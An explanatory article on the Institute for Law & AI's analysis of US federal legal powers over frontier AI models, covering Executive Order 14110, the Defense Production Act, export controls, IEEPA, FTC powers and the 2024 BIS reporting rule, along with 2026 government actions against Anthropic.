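# The Institute for Law &amp; AI on US frontier AI regulation and federal policy

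## LawAI and the federal government's role in AI in 2023

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a nonprofit research organisation that studies how law can govern advanced artificial intelligence. Much of its American work concerns what the federal government may do about frontier models, and under which laws. Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In 2023 the government's legal authority over them was unclear. Congress had passed no statute written for such models, and on 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed duties on their developers under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

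### Origins, people and money

LawAI began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez started it with help from Cullen O'Keefe and others, according to LawAI's own account, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. The idea came from the law school's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The first research agenda covered synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions as well as AI, all with future generations in mind. The organisation later decided that AI was the most pressing of these for lawyers and dropped the rest. It was still using its old name in the notes to a June 2023 government filing.

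Winter directs LawAI and also teaches law at the University of Cambridge. O'Keefe, who used to lead a policy team at OpenAI, directs research. The US Law and Policy team, led by Mackenzie Arnold, a former federal appeals court clerk, does most of the work on federal power. Arnold was Managing Director of US Law & Policy by August 2026 (LawAI, 2026). Charlie Bullock is the team's senior research fellow.

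LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 28 core staff, up from 20 a year earlier. Besides publishing, they draft model bills and regulations for state and federal legislatures, review other people's proposals and brief legislative aides. They also run workshops and paid research fellowships, for which applications rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. The US team's ongoing work includes studying which powers regulators already have to make rules, gather information and enforce the law, and which new ones they would need. Two other teams work on the European Union's AI Act and on longer-range ideas, such as AI agents that refuse to break the law.

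LawAI is funded by donations. It spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71 percent of it on staff. In its annual report, LawAI thanks foundations and individuals without naming them, but some donors are publicly known. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, paid for the first two funding rounds. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $75,000 for the summer fellowship as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes LawAI. At least some of the money therefore comes from people who already took the dangers of AI seriously. LawAI says that it has no party affiliation and works across political lines, and readers can check its legal claims against the statutes.

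### Statutes, executive orders and regulations

A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the President's signature. An executive order is a signed instruction from the President to the executive branch. Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, for example, required federal agencies to prioritize AI research in their yearly budgets, according to Public Citizen's *AI Regs Don’t Believe the Hype* (2026). Such an order needs little legal support because it only manages the President's own subordinates, but an order that applies to private companies needs more. In 1952 President Truman ordered the government to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not, since neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power.

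A regulation is an agency rule that binds companies much as a statute does. An agency can issue one only because Congress has delegated a defined part of its lawmaking power to the agency. A court can strike down a rule that exceeds that authority.

Within the Commerce Department, statutes allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to refuse a company permission to export and to compel companies to answer surveys. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of the department, mostly advises. When NTIA asked the public in April 2023 how to hold AI developers to account, the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, pointed out that NTIA "cannot impose binding rules" and could use its eventual report only to persuade.

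Most regulations go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the statute it relies on. Anyone may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency has to consider them, answer the significant points and give its reasons when it publishes the final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Companies can sue, and a court can throw out a rule that the agency has failed to justify. The process often takes a year or more. It also makes a regulation fairly durable, since a new administration must usually go through the same steps to undo it, whereas a President can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one.

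A public comment is one of those submissions, a letter from a company, a think tank or a private citizen. Comments are not counted as votes, but a good one puts an argument on the record that the agency has to address and a judge may later read. Agencies also collect comments before they have proposed anything, as NTIA did with its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written replies. At about the same time, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was gathering views for a national AI strategy, and its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set a deadline of 7 July.

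### A comment on how agencies count costs

In June 2023, LawAI commented on a draft revision of Circular A-4, the instructions that federal agencies follow when they weigh the benefits and costs of a major regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, had written the draft and invited comments through regulations.gov (OMB, 2023). A large enough federal rule on frontier models would have to go through this kind of analysis. If the analyst leaves out a rare disaster that a rule is meant to prevent, the rule's benefits will seem too small to justify its costs.

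In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) asked OMB to make sure that analysts counted catastrophes, even very unlikely ones. They wanted a minimum time frame for every analysis and a definition of "important" and "likely" effects broad enough to include such catastrophes. They also wanted full review of any regulation that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, even one that seemed minor.

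Winter and colleagues' boldest request was for a discount rate of zero in a narrow set of cases where the harm is irreversible. Economists discount future costs at a yearly rate r, so a harm H that falls t years from now counts today as H/(1 + r)^t. At 3 percent, a loss of $1 billion a century away counts as about $52 million. The usual reason to discount is that people can invest a resource they hold today and have more of it later. Winter and colleagues said this reasoning fails for things that nobody can replace. They noted a standard objection, from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell, that a zero rate can lead governments to postpone protective programmes. They did not work through another difficulty, which is that without discounting even a small permanent loss adds up without limit, so the result depends on the year in which the analyst stops counting.

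Winter and colleagues mention AI in a footnote, writing that the release of a powerful model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, "may be irreversible and lead to misuse". NTIA took up that issue eight months later. OMB issued the revised circular in November 2023, and President Trump ordered its withdrawal on 31 January 2025.

### Licensing, registration and reporting

People who wanted federal rules for frontier models in 2023 differed on how much control the government should have. Under licensing, an activity may not go ahead without the government's permission. For example, a company needs a license from BIS to ship advanced AI chips from the United States to China. Registration only requires a company to enter itself or its product on an official list. NTIA eventually recommended something like this, with registries of high-risk AI deployments, incidents and audits, according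 to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024). A reporting requirement obliges a company to give the government information, but the company doesn't need permission to operate. For example, companies must respond when BIS surveys an industry that matters to defence.

These categories can overlap. A register works much like a license if the agency can remove names from it, and officials who read an alarming report will want some power to act on it.

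The best-known proposal of the year was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including O'Keefe. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They therefore called for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed about AI development, and enforcement, possibly including licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told a Senate subcommittee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework in September. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, Jonas Schuett, Anderljung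 and colleagues also called for regulation specific to frontier models, though they conceded that its scope was hard to define. Schuett was another founding member of the Legal Priorities Project, so people close to LawAI helped write both papers.

In its July 2024 survey of federal powers, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI named the most demanding version "AI Oversight". The government would track and license AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and would also license the models' release. LawAI treats this as a promising strategy that would almost certainly need new legislation.

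The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed licensing in June 2023, arguing that it was not feasible to stop capable models from spreading and that a licensing regime would concentrate the industry in a few firms. The Center for Growth and Opportunity preferred to leave accountability to the market, where companies already offer audits and certifications to win customers. That approach is reasonable when the customers themselves are harmed, but weaker when the harm falls on strangers. Advocates of licensing worried most about harms to strangers, such as an attack that a model has helped someone to plan.

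### Executive Order 14110

Most of Biden's order dealt with the government's own work. LawAI's analysis concentrated on the few provisions that concerned developers of the most capable models, cloud companies that rent out computing power, and the publication of model weights. The order called the most capable models "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. None of these provisions required a developer to get a license.

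Section 4.2(a) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover three matters:

- the training of the model and the security around that training
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm

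Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them. Until Commerce set its own technical thresholds, section 4.2(b) applied the reporting duty to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10^26 threshold was several times what outside researchers estimated had been used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so the duty was aimed at future models.

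The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President direct, fund and survey industry for the national defense. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies section 705 as the main provision used, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The word "otherwise" mattered because Commerce said on social media that it had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024, yet it had published no proposed rule or further details when LawAI wrote its survey. The public had therefore been unable to read or comment on the requirements developers faced.

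Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobby groups questioned whether any of this was lawful. They argued that the DPA exists to increase production and that AI was not a national emergency. In its survey, LawAI calls these arguments "legally dubious". It seems right about the first, at least for reporting, because section 705 is about gathering information, and a company that files a report may still build whatever it likes. History gave the critics more support, as LawAI acknowledges. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had also objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and run them. His objection was not legally binding, but it shows how unusual the 2023 order was. No court ever ruled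 on whether the order was lawful.

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. A developer abroad that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them over the internet. Under section 4.2(c), Commerce had to propose rules that would make US cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Under section 4.2(d), US providers would have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services verified the identity of foreign customers. Both provisions built on an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, and both rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

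Section 4.6 required only a study of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outside researchers can examine these models and small firms can build on them, but users can also remove their safeguards, and developers cannot withdraw them once they are released. Biden gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks, benefits and possible policies, and NTIA carried out the study in 2024.

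Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had proposed a formal reporting rule four months earlier. The revocation did not change the DPA or IEEPA, since only Congress can repeal a statute.

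## The July 2024 survey of existing federal powers and how they were later used

Executive Order 14110 relied on two statutes to reach AI developers and cloud companies. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale, Arnold, Maas and Winter looked for any other laws the executive branch might use without waiting for Congress. They asked how far each could help the government carry out the three parts of AI Oversight: tracking or licensing AI hardware, tracking or licensing the creation of frontier models, and licensing the models' release.

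In its July 2024 survey, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing law could not supply the whole regime, and that in most cases a President should not create such a large licensing programme without Congress. The survey covers eleven groups of laws, from the most useful to the least. For each one, the institute estimated roughly how likely the government was to use it, in words because percentages would have suggested more confidence than it had. It did not predict who would win in court, because that would depend on the details of each rule. Inclusion in the survey does not imply endorsement, since the institute deliberately included some uses that it thought improbable or open to serious legal challenge.

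In its July 2024 survey, LawAI considered five powers promising: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), conditions on federal money, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2026 the government used or threatened to use three of these against AI developers, and each case involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. LawAI does not seem to have revisited its ranking since then, so the comparison between the survey and these events is not its own.

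### The Defense Production Act

Apart from the information-gathering power in section 705, the DPA has three parts that could matter for AI. Title I lets the President require companies to fill government orders before others (the "priorities" power) and control how materials, services and facilities are distributed (the "allocations" power). Bullock and colleagues described how an administration might use these powers as a partial licensing system. BIS would write safety requirements, then either allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met them or order the other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models.

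No administration had tried anything like that. None had used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps because its scope was unclear. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the priorities power in its traditional way, to get masks and ventilators made faster. LawAI therefore thought such an aggressive use of Title I was unlikely.

Title III lets the government offer subsidies, loans and promises to buy. In March 2023, for example, Biden authorized spending under it on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. The government could attach tracking or safety conditions to such contracts, but the conditions would bind only the companies that took the money. The fund is also small unless Congress adds to it.

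Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defense with the President's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Competitors who agree to slow down together can otherwise look like a cartel. With approval, AI developers could share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards or agree on a pace for larger training runs. LawAI thought this could amount to a voluntary substitute for licensing, but a developer can refuse to join.

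In February 2026 the government threatened to use the DPA for a purpose LawAI had not considered. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, and said he might otherwise invoke the DPA. LawAI republished *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. He thought that Hegseth probably meant Title I, and that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded.

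If the Pentagon only wanted the contractual limits removed, it could argue that it was ordering the same model on different terms. The allocations power lets the President set whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that Claude without those limits was a product it did not sell, and the DPA regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Bullock, quoted by Rozenshtein, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". The Pentagon would have had a weaker case for demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

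Bullock expected that a company resisting a formal order would comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and go straight to court. Instead, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk under a procurement statute, as the law firm Jones Walker recounted. LawAI's forecast about Title I barely held up. Hegseth wanted to use the power to remove some safety requirements, whereas the survey had treated it as a way to impose them on developers.

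The DPA was due to expire in September 2025 and lapsed from October to November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. A stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, extended it again to 11 December 2026. A pending bill, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would add five years and amend the Act. Section 708 has no expiry date, so voluntary agreements would remain possible even if the rest lapsed.

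Trump continued to use the Defense Production Act for physical goods. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported one such case in October.

### Export controls before 2026

BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which LawAI's survey ranked second. The EAR's main list includes more than 3,000 items that companies need a license to export to at least some countries. An engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague there may also have exported it to that colleague's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

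Other EAR rules depend on the customer or the purpose. One requires a license for almost any item if the exporter knows or suspects it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another requires Americans to get a license before "supporting" such work in any way, even by performing a contract.

BIS can apply these rules to a single company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that a particular transaction now needs a license. Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022 that covered sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

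Bullock and colleagues wrote that BIS had used export controls mostly on hardware but could in theory extend them to the creation and release of models. They rated new uses of this kind "likely in the near future". They expected the main legal obstacles to be the First Amendment and the EAR's exemption for published software.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the letter as the first use of export controls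 to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

The reason was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, set out the two sides' conflicting accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a grave flaw and that Anthropic had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses, which other companies' public models could also find.

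Commerce cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

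The EAR provision fits the order badly, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian office worker. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* similarly notes that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never one that covered every foreign national in the world.

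Lawyers argued most about whether using a hosted model is an export. A Claude user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

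Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes the argument further. For users inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count. Commerce could answer that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But people can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code from the program itself, and the deemed-export rule still leaves finished programs out. If such laborious copying does not make a program's use a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

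Part of the order had a better argument behind it. The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a model's answer might qualify if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. Model weights fit the rules more easily, so the rules would cover foreign employees who handle them. Neither point supports a ban on all foreign use, since most answers have nothing to do with weapons and customers never handle the weights, so the objectors had the stronger case on hosted access.

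No judge decided the matter. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Commerce eased the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with extra filters that blocked more cybersecurity work and, for a time, also sent some ordinary coding tasks to an older model. It also promised the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump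 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The episode gave developers reason to see the government's voluntary scheme as voluntary only in a limited sense. An executive order of 2 June had invited them to show officials new models up to 30 days before release. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter, and said none needed to.

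LawAI does not seem to have published anything on the June controls. Its survey had identified the right power and the right instrument two years earlier. It was less accurate about the legal fight, which was much more about the meaning of "export" than about free speech, although the customer's lawsuit raised a related argument about "informational materials". Commerce could also have used another idea in the survey to avoid having to show that there was an "export". The rule against "supporting" prohibited work applies to what Americans do, so giving someone access to a model might break it even if nothing crosses a border. But that rule covers only certain kinds of work, and it could not have justified a ban on every foreign user.

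The letter also bears on LawAI's short answer of "no". For eighteen days the government licensed the release of two frontier models under existing law, or at least acted as if it could. It did this for only one developer and published no standard that a model had to meet. This was far from the comprehensive regime LawAI had defined, and it arguably had the drawbacks of licensing without the predictability.

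### IEEPA and foreign cloud customers

A President can use IEEPA only in an emergency that comes largely from abroad, but Bullock and colleagues noted that it was the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. They suggested that it could support a partial license. For example, an American developer might have to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas, and a foreign developer might have to meet security standards before selling in the United States.

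However, Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA, and it is unclear whether model weights fall under that exception. The Harvard Law Review essay gives this as one reason why IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June controls. Another is that the Treasury office that runs most IEEPA sanctions has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

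The government's main attempt to use IEEPA for AI was the cloud-customer rule that Commerce proposed on 29 January 2024. Besides the reports and reseller checks that Biden's order had called for, the rule would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their own foreign customers. It would also have let the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict certain foreign users' access. LawAI observed that this use of IEEPA caused much less controversy than the reporting duty for American developers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in a version of its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* that was based on a March 2025 copy.

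The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The Court reasoned that taxation belongs to Congress, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains. The decision doesn't directly threaten a rule like the one requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because that duty is not a tax. But it makes ambitious readings of the statute riskier, such as basing a licensing regime for frontier models on a few general words about foreign transactions.

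### Conditions on federal contracts and grants

The government can also use its contracts to place conditions on AI developers. Under the Procurement Act, the President may set policies for federal purchasing, and courts usually accept a contract condition if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient buying. LawAI's survey cites an existing purchasing rule that requires contractors who supply refrigerators and air conditioners to track and report chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A similar clause could stop an AI contractor from releasing any sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe.

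Attaching conditions to grants is harder, because that power ultimately belongs to Congress. A developer can also escape either kind of condition by giving up federal money. Partly to prevent this, Bullock and colleagues proposed forbidding contractors to do business with companies that ignored the conditions. They admitted this would be new and aggressive, but thought it would probably hold up in court.

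In its July 2024 survey, LawAI rated some use of funding conditions for AI oversight "reasonably likely". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, a condition unrelated to making models safer. The order led to the clash with Anthropic, and the supply-chain designation that followed was also a purchasing measure. LawAI was right that the government could use contracts to put pressure on a developer, but it had assumed that officials would do so to add safeguards.

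### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

Bullock and colleagues saw the FTC's data security lawsuits as a template for regulating AI. The agency argued that careless protection of customers' data was itself unfair. Most of the companies settled, agreeing to follow security practices and accept outside audits, and in several cases the FTC made companies delete AI models built from illegally collected data. The FTC could bring the same kind of case against a developer that released a frontier model without reasonable precautions. It does not have to wait for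 harm to occur, and it can sometimes sue a company whose product gave others the means to deceive people.

This would create something like a license, one settlement at a time, if the courts agreed. But section 5 protects consumers, and commentators LawAI cited called it an "awkward tool" against dangers such as weapons development. Section 6(b) is better suited to tracking because it lets the FTC study an industry and demand confidential business information from companies without accusing them of anything.

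In 2024 LawAI saw "little indication" that the FTC wanted a larger role in AI safety. The FTC's AI cases had been modest, such as an August 2023 action against Automators for exaggerating what its AI tools could do. LawAI also worried that the agency's divisive political reputation could make AI safety more partisan. LawAI rated the FTC "somewhat likely" to help track the creation of models and unlikely to license them.

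### The weaker powers

The remaining laws either touch AI only indirectly or would need a court to accept a very generous reading.

| Power | Possible use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing computers in a war or national emergency | No President has used it, and courts may not apply it to AI |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Blocking foreign investment in AI and chip companies | It reviews investments, not models |
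| Atomic Energy Act | Requiring permits for models that could produce secret nuclear weapons data | Free speech, and the need to show that a developer expected harm |
| Copyright law | Halting training on copyrighted works | It depends on private lawsuits, and Congress would probably step in |
| Antitrust law | Letting developers cooperate on safety | Any agreement is voluntary and may itself be unlawful |
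| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Suing to stop the release of a dangerous model | The developer must "knowingly" assist weapons work |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Controlling models that could help people obtain dangerous pathogens | The health department reads its own power narrowly |

Copyright law could have had the most abrupt effect. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each work infringed, and the plaintiffs suing OpenAI alleged that it trained its models on more than 100,000 copyrighted works, so the theoretical maximum exceeded $15 billion. Bullock and colleagues thought that a ruling on that scale might briefly stop large training runs in the United States. Congress would then have to intervene, and could also add a licensing requirement.

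## Reporting, definitions and open weights, 2024 to January 2025

On 11 September 2024, two months after LawAI published its survey of federal powers, BIS proposed a rule that would make the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 a lasting regulation. BIS had already sent a one-time compulsory survey to selected AI companies on 26 January. The proposed rule would require companies to report every quarter for as long as they trained very large models or acquired very large computing clusters.

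### What companies would have had to report

The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives two triggers for reporting. The first is any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The second is building or acquiring a cluster that links its machines at more than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Biden's order had set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second, so BIS was narrowing the cluster test slightly. BIS also planned a separate survey for biological models.

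A company that did either of these things, or planned to within six months, would email BIS by a fixed date each quarter. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fill in any gaps in its answers and 7 days to reply to follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time on the follow-ups. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

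The questions had to cover the matters listed in Biden's order, such as the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming. BIS wanted to see tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. It could also ask about other topics, because they "may not be limited to" those listed. The answers would be confidential. BIS thought that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds, and it estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year.

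The proposal would have added a section to BIS's survey regulations, which carry civil and criminal penalties. Anyone who willfully ignores a BIS survey can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the risk of prosecution would have mattered more.

### An example: a run of 2 × 10^26 operations

Suppose the rule had been in force in March 2025, when a developer decided to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token:

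6 × 10^12 × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^26

That is twice the threshold. A cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about 58 days. If the developer planned to start on 1 August, the exchange with BIS might have gone like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The developer reports the run, since this notice covers plans up to 15 October |
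| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | The answers are due |
| 10 June | BIS asks for clarification |
| 17 June | The clarification is due |
| 15 July | The developer lists the run again in its next quarterly notice |
| 1 August | Training starts |
| 15 October | The developer reports the run as something it has done |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | The developer confirms each quarter that it has nothing new to report |

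The developer would not have needed BIS's approval. If its answers had alarmed officials, they would have needed another legal power to stop the training run. The timetable also had a gap, because a company that decided on 20 April to begin training in May would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July.

### Bullock's defense of the rule

LawAI's Charlie Bullock (2024) wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the proposal was important and that few people had noticed it. He argued that section 705 of the DPA clearly allowed it. The section lets the President collect whatever information he thinks "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" over the years to include homeland security, energy production and critical infrastructure.

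BIS wrote its justification to fit those terms. It expected makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software to build frontier models into their products. The government therefore needed to know which companies were developing such models, how reliable they were and how well the companies protected them from theft.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, repeated the critics' earlier objection in its comment to BIS. It argued that the DPA is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in ordinary times for purposes with no direct link to defense production. Bullock replied that presidents of both parties had done so for decades, for instance to get natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese companies from buying into American chip firms.

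Those examples show that the DPA applies beyond wartime factories, but both relied on parts of the Act other than section 705. Bullock's textual argument is stronger because section 705 does not require an emergency. He quoted Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that the section "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker also predicted that using it on AI companies would cause controversy.

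Bullock agreed with critics that collecting information indefinitely was new. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, but under this rule it could keep updating its questions as models changed. Bullock saw that as a benefit, because officials would learn through practice what to ask and how to interpret the answers. Companies had already promised to share some safety information, but they could choose what to share and when.

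A critic could answer that an agency that can question a handful of companies indefinitely, on almost any topic, is close to supervising them. Bullock accepted that people could reasonably make this policy argument. The law does impose one limit, because Section 705 covers only information that helps to administer the DPA. BIS would therefore have struggled to justify questions about a chatbot's political opinions, for example.

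The companies that would have had to report did not object to reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for twice-yearly instead of quarterly reports, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of what it sent. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to make sure that safe and reliable AI remained available. That would have removed much of the flexibility Bullock valued. Some commenters wanted a stronger rule. In the Future of Life Institute's submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller red-teaming reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips.

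### What happened to the rule

Bullock thought a lawsuit was unlikely, since probably only a company covered by the rule could bring one. He also wrote that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped the rule. He last edited the post on 30 October 2024, six days before the presidential election. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it after he won, before BIS had issued a final rule.

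The forecast was therefore correct as worded but not very informative, because the exception was about as likely as not to apply. At the end of the post, Bullock left out the condition and wrote that BIS would probably adopt some amended version "in the near future", which was wrong. His prediction about lawsuits was never really tested, because there was no final rule to challenge.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the United States had mostly not required AI developers to register or share information, and had little chance of doing so soon. It described the government's powers to gather such information at the time as "almost nonexistent". This conflicts with Bullock's reading of section 705, which Trump's revocation had left in place, unless "powers" means only requirements that an agency is enforcing.

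A final rule would have been harder to remove than the order. But under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in the new Congress and Trump's signature would have been enough to overturn a rule issued that late.

### Which models a rule should cover

BIS's rule for models depended on a single number, 10^26. Choosing such a number is both a technical and a legal decision. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) distinguishes statutory definitions, which only a legislature can change, from regulatory definitions, which an agency can update within its existing authority.

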